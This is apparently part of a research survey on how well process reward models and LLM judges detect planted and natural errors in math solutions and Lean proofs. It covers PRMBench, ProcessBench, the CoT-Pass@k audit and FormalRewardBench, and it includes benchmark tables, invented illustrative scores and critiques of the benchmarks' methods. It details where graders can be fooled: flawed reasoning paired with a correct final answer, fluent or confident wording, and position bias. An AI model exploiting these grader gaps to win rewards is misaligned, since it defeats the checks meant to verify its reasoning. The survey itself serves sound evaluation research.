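Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two process reward models and calculated a solution's overall reward differently for each. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates at every step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used the last step's score, R = r_n. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score, R = min(r_1, …, r_n).

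Suppose a shopper buys six notebooks at $4 each, gets 25% off and pays with a $50 note. How much change does she get? A correct solution has five steps:

1. The notebooks cost 6 × 4 = $24.
2. The discount is 25% of $24, or $6.
3. She pays 24 − 6 = $18.
4. Her change is 50 − 18 = $32.
5. The answer is $32.

The corrupted copy says in step 3 that 24 − 6 = $16 and carries this number forward, so its answer is $34. Steps 4 and 5 contain no new mistake. A model that grades each step on its own merits may score them highly, while a model that estimates the chance of success should not, because the answer is now wrong. These invented scores show both cases:

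| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Last-step rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Corrupted, model grades each step | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Corrupted, model estimates success | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, the flaw lowers the score by 0.90 under the minimum rule but by only 0.12 under the last-step rule, although the model clearly detected it. In the bottom row, the flaw lowers the score by more than 0.8 under either rule.

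The rules also differ on errors that don't affect the rest of the solution. If step 3 were correct but included a false remark about how shops price notebooks, the answer would still be $32. A model that estimates the chance of success could reasonably keep its last score near 0.97, but under the minimum rule, one low step score would give the whole solution a low score.

The minimum rule can also hide errors. If a sound but unusual step already scores 0.30, an error that lowers another step to 0.35 doesn't change the solution's score. A false alarm on any one step also lowers the solution's score as much as a real error would, and longer solutions have more steps where that can happen.

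Many researchers multiply the step scores instead. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built the Qwen model, did this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* when they tested how well the model picks the best of eight solutions. Multiplying penalizes longer solutions. Ten sound steps scored 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. Deleting a necessary step can therefore raise the score, unless the model marks down the gap.

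Zheng (*StrictPRMBench*, 2026) measured this effect by adding a solution with one step deleted to a pool of 32 and checking whether the top choice changed. Across seven scoring models and two test sets, the choice changed 9.6 percentage points more often when multiplying the step scores than when taking their geometric mean, which corrects for length. For the Qwen model, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance.

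The best rule for combining step scores seems to depend on the training labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last-step rule worked poorly for models trained on human step labels and much better for models trained on automatic labels. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), the last-step rule beat both the minimum and the product for a model trained on estimated chances of success. But these experiments measured how well each rule selects solutions, so they don't establish which is most sensitive to a planted error. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the minimum but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

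### Edits that should and shouldn't change the score

Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by editing language models' solutions to math problems in eight ways. Four are control edits that change only the wording or its order. Another inserts a false assumption into the reasoning. The remaining three leave the solution alone and change the question, by swapping it for an unrelated one, altering its numbers or removing it. The average changes in reward were:

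| Edit | Qwen, minimum rule | Skywork, last-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Padding | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shortening | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question altered | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing and padding moved the reward by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. With false assumptions, Qwen's reward fell by about 1 for some solutions and hardly moved for the others. If every reward had either fallen by exactly 1 or stayed the same, the average change of −0.78 would mean that Qwen detected 78% of the false assumptions. Skywork's reward changed less.

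Some of the difference between the models may come from the kind of error the edit adds. In the paper's example, the edit adds a sentence to a solution about remainders after division by 20, assuming that two numbers, a and b, are greater than 20. The assumption is unjustified, which makes it a logical flaw, but the calculation shown doesn't depend on it. There is therefore little reason for Skywork to rate the solution as less likely to succeed. Qwen is meant to find flawed steps, and under the minimum rule one such step is enough to lower the whole solution's score. Scoring both models under both rules would help show how much of the difference is due to the rule.

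The results for unrelated questions are contradictory. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalized the mismatch, with a peak near −0.8, while Qwen largely failed to detect it, which would reverse the pattern for false assumptions. But their averages show a larger drop for Qwen. Skywork's average is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its rewards can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Either the description or the averages must be wrong.

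The vetting also favors the paper's conclusion that these models ignore style but miss errors. GPT-4o checked the edits, but people reviewed only the pairs whose reward changed by more than 0.5 and discarded those with confounding problems. This could remove harmless edits that caused large changes, making the models look less sensitive to style. People did not review false assumptions that caused little change, so an edit that left the solution correct could count as a missed error.

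### Does the question matter?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had earlier run similar tests that focused on the question. They measured how far the last-step score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model moved in either direction. Removing the question generally moved the score least. Swapping it for another moved the score more, and replacing its numbers with random ones moved it most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Tiwari and colleagues' averages also show a larger reaction to altered numbers than to unrelated questions, and this agreement is some reason to trust the averages over the written description.

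Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and mostly don't check whether it follows from the question. The small effect of removing the question is weak evidence for this. A correct solution is still correct without the question, and its first steps often repeat the important numbers, so a competent grader could work out what the question was. Altering the numbers usually makes the solution wrong, and this had the largest effect. The more worrying result is that the model's scores changed less when the solution was for an entirely different problem.

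Their selection experiment shows that the question does matter. A small Llama model averaged 24.8% on four math test sets with a single attempt. When a process reward model picked the best of eight attempts, accuracy rose to 33.0%. It was 31.1% when the reward model was given no question and 23.2% when it was given the wrong one. Removing the question cut the gain by about a quarter, and a wrong question eliminated it.

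Much of checking a mathematical solution is checking its consistency. A step is wrong if it contradicts an earlier one or uses a number that differs from the question's. To show that a model checks only coherence, researchers would need to test it on solutions that are coherent and match the question but rely on a false theorem.

### PRMBench: planted errors by type

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) plants such errors, along with several other kinds, in correct solutions from PRM800K, a public dataset with human labels for each step. GPT-4o rewrote the solutions using separate instructions for each type of flaw. Another category contains only correct alternative solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 cases, averaging 13.4 steps, and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the modifications reasonable. If the rest are similar, several hundred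 cases may have faulty edits.

The score combines how well a model identifies flawed steps with how well it identifies sound ones, and random guessing gets 50:

| Planted flaw | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Skywork-PRM-7B | o1-mini (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
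| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.1 | 67.1 | 67.7 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 72.2 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 74.5 |
| False statement made confidently | 86.1 | 78.6 | 69.9 | 72.3 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Redundant steps are the hardest type for the process reward models, but Song and colleagues note that they don't make a solution incorrect. A model trained to find wrong steps is right to accept a step that is true but unnecessary. Among the flaws that clearly damage an argument, missing conditions are the hardest, with an average score of 54.4 across the 14 open process reward models. Similarly, the judges in FBI had trouble with removed facts.

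Some process reward models accept most steps, even flawed ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of sound steps but caught only 21.2% of flawed ones. GPT-4o was better balanced, accepting 82.9% of sound steps and catching 58.2% of flawed ones.

The paper's sample case shows how artificial the planted errors can be. The task is to compute a product of four terms containing cosines, and GPT-4o inserted a digression about the formula for a sum of sines, which is no help with a product. The formula is a true identity, but the step that states it is labeled an error. A later step makes a real mistake by setting the sine of 45 degrees to 1. After a remark that this work "doesn't help", the solution reaches the correct answer of 1/8 and ends with a statement that "the mistake" didn't change the result, which few solutions with natural errors would include.

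### ProcessBench: natural errors

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written for school, competition and Olympiad problems. Tiwari and colleagues edited this same collection. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared the whole solution correct. Three experts had to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts disagreed. Marking only the first error avoids the problem in the notebook example, where nobody can be certain whether the later steps are right.

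A grader succeeds on a flawed solution if it identifies the first wrong step, and on a sound one if it finds no error. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a grader that accepts everything gets 0. Zhang and colleagues report that on Omni-MATH, the subset with the hardest problems, a model trained on automatically labeled steps accepted 95% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

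The automatic labels probably explain much of that leniency. To label a step, developers have a language model complete the solution several times from that point and count how often it reaches the right answer. But the model can recover from a mistake or reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so a wrong step may get a good label. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 860,000 solutions with automatic labels and another on 264,000 with human labels. The model trained on human labels averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for the one trained on automatic labels. But the model trained on automatic labels was slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions (65.9% against 64.9%), where only the final answer counts.

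The ProcessBench and PRMBench scores have different scales, but they can be compared across models:

| Model | PRMBench, planted errors | ProcessBench, all problems | ProcessBench, MATH problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (judge) | 68.8 | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 66.8 | 61.9 | 63.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 | 53.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (judge) | 63.6 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 | 29.5 |

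Nine models appear in both papers' results, and the rank correlation between their two sets of scores is 0.83, so the benchmarks largely agree on which models are better. But Skywork's model is within two points of GPT-4o on PRMBench's planted errors and 20 points behind on ProcessBench's natural ones. The 20-point gap shrinks to 10 on problems from MATH, the source of PRMBench's problems, so about half of it comes from ProcessBench's harder problems. The rest may come from the difference between planted and natural errors that RewardBench 2 also found, or from the different scoring.

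Both benchmarks are still in use, but recent papers mostly compare small models. *GPRM* (2026) lists only two proprietary judges for ProcessBench, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with their 2024 scores. The strongest models of 2026 may well beat o1-mini's 87.9. Training without step labels has also improved. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports F1 scores 8 to 14 points above a language-model judge's, depending on the subset. But *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports an average of only 27.7 for a model trained on ordinary automatic labels. The paper's new labeling method raised the PRMBench score by about 22% over those labels.

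PRMBench takes its solutions from PRM800K, so its scores may be unreliable for models trained on that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves those models out for this reason.

### Fluency detection or limited skill

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. When discussing the edits described here, however, they write only that the results could indicate this. Their caution is justified, because a verifier of limited skill would produce much the same results. It would ignore rephrasing, catch the errors within its ability and miss the rest.

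Indifference to rephrasing is consistent with both explanations, because GPT-4o's rewordings are probably about as fluent as the originals and a fluency detector would score them about the same. The errors are more informative, because altering the numbers in the question lowered Qwen's reward by 0.85 on average even though the solution's wording stayed the same. Qwen therefore can't be scoring only the solution's fluency. It must at least compare the numbers in the solution with those in the question, although this may be a fairly shallow check.

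We would also expect a weak verifier to miss errors when the problems are hard. Skywork-PRM-7B's score on ProcessBench falls from 70.8 on school problems to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Even experts with reference solutions had difficulty with flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Among the flawed solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on only 48% for Omni-MATH, compared with 67% for school problems. This evidence isn't conclusive, however, because harder problems probably also look less like a reward model's training data.

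Researchers could test whether a reward model responds to fluency or correctness by varying the two independently. They would write each solution in four versions: fluent and correct, clumsy and correct, fluent and wrong, and clumsy and wrong. A model that rewards fluency would score the clumsy correct version below the fluent wrong one, while a model that checks the reasoning would do the opposite whenever it detected the error.

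Another test would keep the wording fixed and vary how hard the error is to check, for example by comparing a wrong product of two single-digit numbers with a wrong product of two four-digit numbers. A model that checks the math but does it poorly should catch the first error far more often, while a model that responds to fluency should miss both about equally. Researchers could also word each error in several ways. A model that lacks the skill to recognize an error should miss it in every wording, but if the model responds to fluency, whether it catches the error should depend on the wording.

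The inserted assumptions need a control as well. Qwen may give a lower reward to any step that introduces an assumption, even a justified one. Inserting a true assumption at the same place, such as a condition already stated in the question, would test whether the reward falls because the inserted sentence is false.

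## Flawed reasoning that the final answer does not reveal

A judge can catch many planted errors in mathematics without reading the reasoning, by solving the problem itself and rejecting any solution whose final answer differs from its own. This method would work well when the error changes the answer, but it would miss invalid steps that lead to the right answer. It also would not work on proofs, where the question already states the conclusion. Testing whether a judge checks reasoning therefore requires solutions whose final answers do not reveal the error.

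For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 such solutions to school and competition problems. They shuffled the steps of a correct solution, deleted an essential step, removed a necessary fact from the question, or had a language model replace the argument with a circular one, always keeping the final answer the same. Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2%, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model caught at least 97.4%. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, so the mathematics was not too hard for them.

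Overlooking a missing step is forgivable, because many readers can follow a solution without it. People who took the same test on easier problems caught 74.5% of flaws overall but were close to chance on missing steps. Overlooking shuffled steps is harder to excuse, because the grading instructions included a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 point.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the answer influences the verdict. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and replaced each model's internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed. The answer strongly affects the verdict, but this doesn't prove that the right answer had kept the models from noticing the flaw, since they should reject a solution with a wrong answer anyway.

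### The CoT-Pass@k audit

Some researchers rely on judges of this kind to measure how well language models reason. The usual metric, Pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. If c of n attempts are right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. To fix this, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@k in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. The formula is the same, but c counts only attempts with both the right answer and reasoning that a judge approves. Suppose two of four attempts have the right answer and the judge approves the reasoning in one of them. Pass@2 is then 1 − 1/6, or 83%, and CoT-Pass@2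 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

The new metric adds something only if the judge notices bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some of their judge's verdicts by hand. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested it and two larger judges with planted errors. They took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models and made five variants of each, 3,600 in total. The notebook problem from the previous section, whose correct answer is $32, can illustrate them:

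| Variant | Edit | Notebook example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean control | none | 24 − 6 = 18, 50 − 18 = 32, answer 32 |
| Intermediate numeric error | one number changed, 40% to 70% of the way through | 24 − 6 = 19, 50 − 18 = 32, answer 32 |
| Truncation error | last quarter of the reasoning deleted, answer kept | 24 − 6 = 18, answer 32 |
| Final-answer error | only the final answer changed | 24 − 6 = 18, 50 − 18 = 32, answer 33 |
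| Consistent final-answer error | the answer's value changed everywhere | 24 − 6 = 18, 50 − 18 = 33, answer 33 |

A program made the edits, so a language model's writing style could not reveal them. Each wrong number is a slight alteration of the right one, such as adding one or swapping two digits. The first two errors leave the final answer correct, so a judge can catch them only by examining the reasoning.

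Each judge graded every variant three times, and the majority decided. R1-distill is the original judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. These are the shares of solutions that the judges rejected:

| Variant | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control (false alarms) | 7.1% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
| Intermediate numeric error | 6.9% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
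| Truncation error | 14.9% | 7.9% | 13.3% |
| Final-answer error | 81.9% | 65.7% | 29.4% |
| Consistent final-answer error | 75.4% | 45.8% | 38.2% |

All three judges rejected solutions with a wrong number in the middle slightly less often than clean ones. With 720 solutions, the error is unlikely to have changed the two larger judges' rejection rates by more than 1.5 points in either direction. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning raised rejection rates by only 3 to 8 points, even though it left a visible break in the text.

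Some of the numeric errors may not justify rejecting a solution. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used the changed number. In the notebook example, the next line still uses 18, so a lenient grader could treat the 19 as a typo. The solutions are long working drafts, with a median of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on four of the five problem sets, and a number in a side calculation may not affect the result. But the judges were asked whether the solution was free of errors in reasoning, so a strict grader should have rejected it. A judge may also have noted the error and approved the solution anyway, as GPT-4-Turbo sometimes did on FBI.

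The judges do react to other differences in reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of those by Qwen2.5 models from 2024 but only 5% of those by newer small models. A judge that looked only at the answer would have rejected both groups at similar rates. The older models' solutions may contain cruder flaws, such as a guess with no derivation, which Wen and colleagues found in one such model's solutions. The audit is good evidence that judges miss a single wrong number in a long draft, but weaker evidence that they ignore the reasoning altogether. In *C2-Faith*, for example, judges caught most illogical steps when checking one step at a time.

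CoT-Pass@k now adds little information beyond Pass@k. With 64 attempts per problem, it was 19.7 points lower than Pass@k for the older models and 4.1 points lower for the newer ones. The newer models usually solve a problem many times, and the judge has to approve only one of those solutions for the problem to count.

### The same problems in three languages

The five problem sets were a 2026 American competition in English, its Turkish and Portuguese translations, a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams. On the translated competition problems, the judges approved clean solutions and rejected wrong answers at rates at most 6.3 points below those for the English originals. On all five sets, they rejected solutions with the intermediate numeric error at a rate within four points of their false-alarm rate on clean solutions.

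The larger differences seem to come from the problems rather than the language. No judge had a false-alarm rate above 1% on the Portuguese exams, which have the shortest solutions. Every judge had its highest false-alarm rate on the Turkish olympiad, where V4-Flash rejected 31% of clean solutions written entirely in English and 6% of those that mixed languages. A wrong final answer raised the rejection rate by 47 to 98 percentage points for the two larger judges, depending on the problem set, and by 15 to 27 points for R1-distill.

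These results provide little evidence about judging reasoning in Turkish or Portuguese, because the Qwen3.5 models wrote their reasoning in English or a mixture of languages even when the question was in another language. The audit therefore varied the language of the question much more than that of the solution.

### What the consistent wrong answer isolates

A judge can catch the plain final-answer error without doing any mathematics, because the reasoning ends in 32 and the last line gives 33. In the consistent version, the reasoning also ends in 33, so the judge has to work out the answer itself or notice that 50 − 18 isn't 33. The difference between the two rejection rates therefore estimates how much the judge relies on agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

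Qwen3.6's rejection rate fell by 20 points when the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer, even though these solutions contain more errors. V4-Flash's fell by 6.5 points. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between reasoning and answer dominates both judges' verdicts. That seems too strong for V4-Flash, which still rejected 75% of the consistent wrong answers. Its results look more like those of a judge that solves the problem and compares answers. The consistent solutions may not be fully consistent, though, because replacing a number throughout a long solution can create new contradictions.

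Both models also accepted small errors more often than large ones. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of consistent wrong answers within 1% of the right answer and 26% of those more than twice the right answer. For V4-Flash, the rates were 34% and 9%. A judge can reject a far-off answer with a rough estimate, but it needs an exact calculation to reject a near miss.

R1-distill rejected more of the consistent errors than of the plain ones, as we would expect from a judge that reads the reasoning and gives less weight to the last line. But it missed the intermediate errors too, and its verdicts were unstable. They conflicted on 22% of the clean solutions for which it gave three verdicts, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6.

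### Flaws that a proof checker confirms

A judge can't grade a proof just by comparing final answers, but it is also harder to establish whether the judge's verdict is correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs for two hard olympiad problems, although all 48 had critical errors. Giving it a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. Judges can also fill in missing reasoning instead of flagging the gap. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), language-model judges accepted a step that applies a rule the solution never cites, while a formal verifier rejected it.

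*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) uses formal proofs, which a program can check completely. The proofs are written in Lean 4, a language in which a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression that must have that type. Lean's type checker tests whether every part of the expression fits, so the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument.

One of the paper's examples is a Lean proof that a < c, given h1: a < b and h2: b < c. The correct proof is "lt_trans h1 h2". The rule lt_trans takes a proof of x < y, then a proof of y < z, and gives a proof of x < z. The flawed version, "lt_trans h2 h1", swaps the two facts. The first now ends in c and the second begins with a, so Lean reports a type mismatch.

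The checker shows whether a proof is valid, but not how serious a flaw is. A mathematician would hardly object to someone citing the right two facts in the wrong order, so the benchmark is stricter than ordinary mathematics in this respect. A judge also needs to know Lean well to score highly on it.

The benchmark has 250 pairs of one correct and one flawed proof, 50 for each of five ways of making the flawed proof. The theorems come from a public set of competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the material for all five:

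- Minimal change: Opus alters one small thing in a correct proof, such as the name of a rule or a fact.
- Added comments: Opus adds explanations to a failed proof by a theorem-proving model, as if the proof were sound.
- Forced mistake: Opus writes a proof with an error typical of language models, such as using a rule in the wrong place.
- Long proof: Opus writes an elaborate proof with many steps that nevertheless fails.
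- Python code: Opus writes a Python program in place of a Lean proof.

The researchers kept only flawed Lean proofs that Lean could read but its type checker rejected. The Python programs didn't go through this filter. The researchers also discarded trivial errors. Such a filter is useful even when an expert has labeled the flaw. The paper's illustration of a long proof ends with "linarith", a Lean command for linear arithmetic, and a comment that it can't prove n + 0 = n. It normally can, so the illustration is probably a valid proof that the filter would have removed.

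### Pointwise and pairwise results

In the pointwise test, the judge scores each proof alone, and pointwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct proof gets a strictly higher score. (For scalar reward models, this measure is usually called pairwise accuracy.) In the pairwise test, the judge sees both proofs together and, as in FBI's side-by-side comparisons, must pick the correct one in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

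Each cell gives pointwise accuracy first and pairwise accuracy second, in percent. The last two judges are open models that their developers trained for grading:

| Judge | Minimal change | Added comments | Forced mistake | Long proof | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52 / 46 | 68 / 52 | 70 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 78 / 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 / 26 | 34 / 40 | 52 / 46 | 46 / 36 | 52 / 38 |
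| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 / 46 | 4 / 20 | 12 / 12 | 4 / 10 | 16 / 30 |
| Selene-1-70B | 46 / 44 | 64 / 44 | 18 / 18 | 10 / 20 | 96 / 96 |
| CompassJudger-1-14B | 42 / 28 | 44 / 34 | 16 / 12 | 12 / 2 | 86 / 100 |

On minimal changes, Opus gave the correct proof a higher score in 52% of pairs, GPT-5.2 in 40% and Gemini in 20%. With 50 pairs, each figure has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Opus may also have an advantage because it planted the errors.

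Gemini's pointwise figures are probably too low. Its row averages 11%, but the paper gives its overall pointwise accuracy as 50.9%. Both numbers would be correct if Gemini returned usable scores for only 55 of the 250 pairs and the breakdown counted the other 195 as failures, since 28 of 250 is 11.2% and 28 of 55 is 50.9%. In that case, Gemini scored at most 37 of the 50 minimal-change pairs. It got 10 right, so its accuracy on the minimal-change pairs it scored would be at least 27%. The same explanation fits the overall scores for Opus (70.1%) and GPT-5.2 (48.9%), with far fewer missing pairs.

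Opus and GPT-5.2 have lower pairwise than pointwise accuracy on minimal changes, even though seeing the proofs side by side should make a one-word change easier to find. Much of the gap comes from the stricter pairwise rule, which requires a model to choose the correct proof in both orders. Over the whole benchmark, Opus chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second, but was right in both orders for only 59.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, evidently chose the first proof almost regardless of content, since it picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second.

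The Python pairs raise the specialized judges' averages but are a weak test of reasoning, because a judge only has to detect that the proof is in the wrong language. CompassJudger's pairwise accuracy is 35% with those pairs and 19% without them, which is below chance. Ulusan and colleagues want reward models that can give partial credit to failed proofs, since Lean can only accept or reject them. But every pair includes a valid proof, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can rank a nearly correct proof above a hopeless one.

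### What the judge can check, and whether wording hides the flaw

In the audit, a judge could solve the problem and compare answers, and the two larger judges' verdicts mostly followed the answer. In FormalRewardBench, both proofs claim the same theorem, so the judge has to examine the steps, which Opus did with some success. The formal proofs may be easier to examine in one respect, because Lean requires every step to be explicit, while the error in the audit is a single number in thousands of words of draft.

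Failures on the two tests can also have different causes. A judge that misses a wrong number in a sum can surely do the arithmetic, so it probably didn't check that line. When a judge misses swapped facts in Lean, it may have checked the line but lacked the knowledge of what the rule requires.

The audit can't show whether confident wording hides a flaw, because its edits left the wording alone. FormalRewardBench gives mixed evidence. CompassJudger did much worse on long proofs than on proofs with minimal changes (2% against 28% in the pairwise test), while Opus and GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on the long proofs. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, another small judge, had a pointwise accuracy of 62% on long proofs but 20% on proofs with added comments, so the comments may have misled it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), as Taşaltı and colleagues summarize it,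 found that weaker judges more readily accept wrong answers that come with fluent reasoning.

The strongest models seem harder to mislead in this way. Sun and colleagues had a language model write their circular solutions in a confident, academic tone, and most judges caught these more easily than plainly worded solutions with a missing step. In one exception, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that appealed to a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. The verdict is debatable, since the solution does mention that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles.

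None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording, because the long, commented and minimally changed proofs contain different errors. Researchers could easily isolate it by having the same judge score each commented proof before and after Opus added the comments, since each began as a failed proof without them.

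## Whether scores fall as more errors are added

A test with one planted error shows whether a grader reacts at all. But real answers often contain several errors, and a system choosing among flawed answers should pick the least harmful one. Error-count tests measure how the score changes as errors are added.

### Three demands on a score

At a minimum, an answer's score should never rise when an error is added (monotonicity). The natural way to measure this is by the share of added errors that raise the score. Researchers need to compare each answer's scores before and after an error is added, because the average over hundreds of answers can fall steadily while many individual scores rise.

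Proportionality is stricter, because it requires each added error to lower the score by about the same amount. The slope of a line fitted to the scores gives the average change per error. Curvature shows whether the drops shrink or grow, and a simple measure of it is the first drop minus the last. Zero means equal drops, and a large positive number means that most of the loss comes with the first error.

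The remaining requirement is severity sensitivity, which means that worse errors should lower the score more. A grader that takes off one point for every error doesn't meet it, even though its deductions are proportional to the number of errors. To measure severity sensitivity, people rate how serious each planted error is, and the researcher calculates the rank correlation between their ratings and the drops in score. The number of errors has to stay the same, or its effect can't be separated from that of severity.

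How steeply a judge's scores fall as errors are added also depends on the scale it uses. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers offered to a judge and converted the results to a common scale. 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those given on an ordinary five-point scale. Finer scales don't always help, however. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), a report on an evaluation contest, notes that judges offered a range from 0 to 100 often used only 0 and 100, which rules out a graded penalty.

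### Equal steps in a Bradley-Terry reward

In a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the difference between two answers' scores represents the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so a drop in score proportional to the number of errors has a definite meaning. Suppose each error lowers the score by 0.8 points (an invented figure). People should then prefer the clean answer σ(0.8) = 69% of the time after one error, σ(1.6) = 83% after two and σ(2.4) = 92% after three. The percentage rises by less each time because it can't pass 100%, but the odds grow by the same factor of about 2.2 with every error (2.2:1, 5:1, 11:1). People should also prefer an answer with one error to an answer with two 69% of the time.

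Log-odds are also a natural unit for severity. If people prefer the clean answer 60% of the time over one with a minor slip and 95% of the time over one with a serious mistake, the penalties should be 0.4 and 2.9 points. The serious mistake should therefore lower the score about as much as seven minor slips.

Training on order alone doesn't produce equal steps. Here are two invented reward models that score the same four versions of an answer and cover the same range:

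| Errors in the answer | Equal steps | Nearly flat after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Slope | −0.80 | −0.73 |
| Curvature (first drop minus last) | 0 | 2.1 |
| Pairwise accuracy, all six pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Average loss, clean against corrupted | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Both models rank every pair correctly, so they have the same pairwise accuracy. If every training pair sets the clean answer against a corrupted one, no pair compares one error with two. The nearly flat model then has the lower loss, because it scores all three corrupted versions far below the clean one.

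On pairs of neighbors (no errors against one, one against two, two against three), the equal steps here would have the lower average loss, 0.37 compared with 0.46, but only because the three kinds of pair are equally common. If one kind were more common, the best fit within the same range would have a wider gap between the two scores in that pair, whether or not the extra error did more harm. The gaps have a definite best size only when people sometimes disagree, because the loss is then lowest where each gap matches the log-odds of their choices.

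In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) model a reward in which answers have whole-number levels of quality. The levels are s points apart on average, and each score also includes a deviation of less than s/2 in either direction. They prove that the scores then always rank answers from different levels correctly. If we assume that each added error lowers quality by one level, the resulting drop in score can be anywhere between zero and 2s. If the deviations are evenly distributed, one drop in eight is less than half the average size.

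Their example from a real scalar model is messier. An early Skywork model scored answers to a request for someone who won at Wimbledon in 2019. Novak Djokovic got −1.3 and Robert Farah got −19.3, although both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8. Replacing Djokovic with Sock lowers the score by 17.5 points, while replacing Farah with Sock raises it by 0.5. The error is the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how familiar each name is or how strongly the model connects it with Wimbledon.

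In the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give credit when every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and also when the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. This tests the spacing of scores but not the effect of adding a second or third error to an answer.

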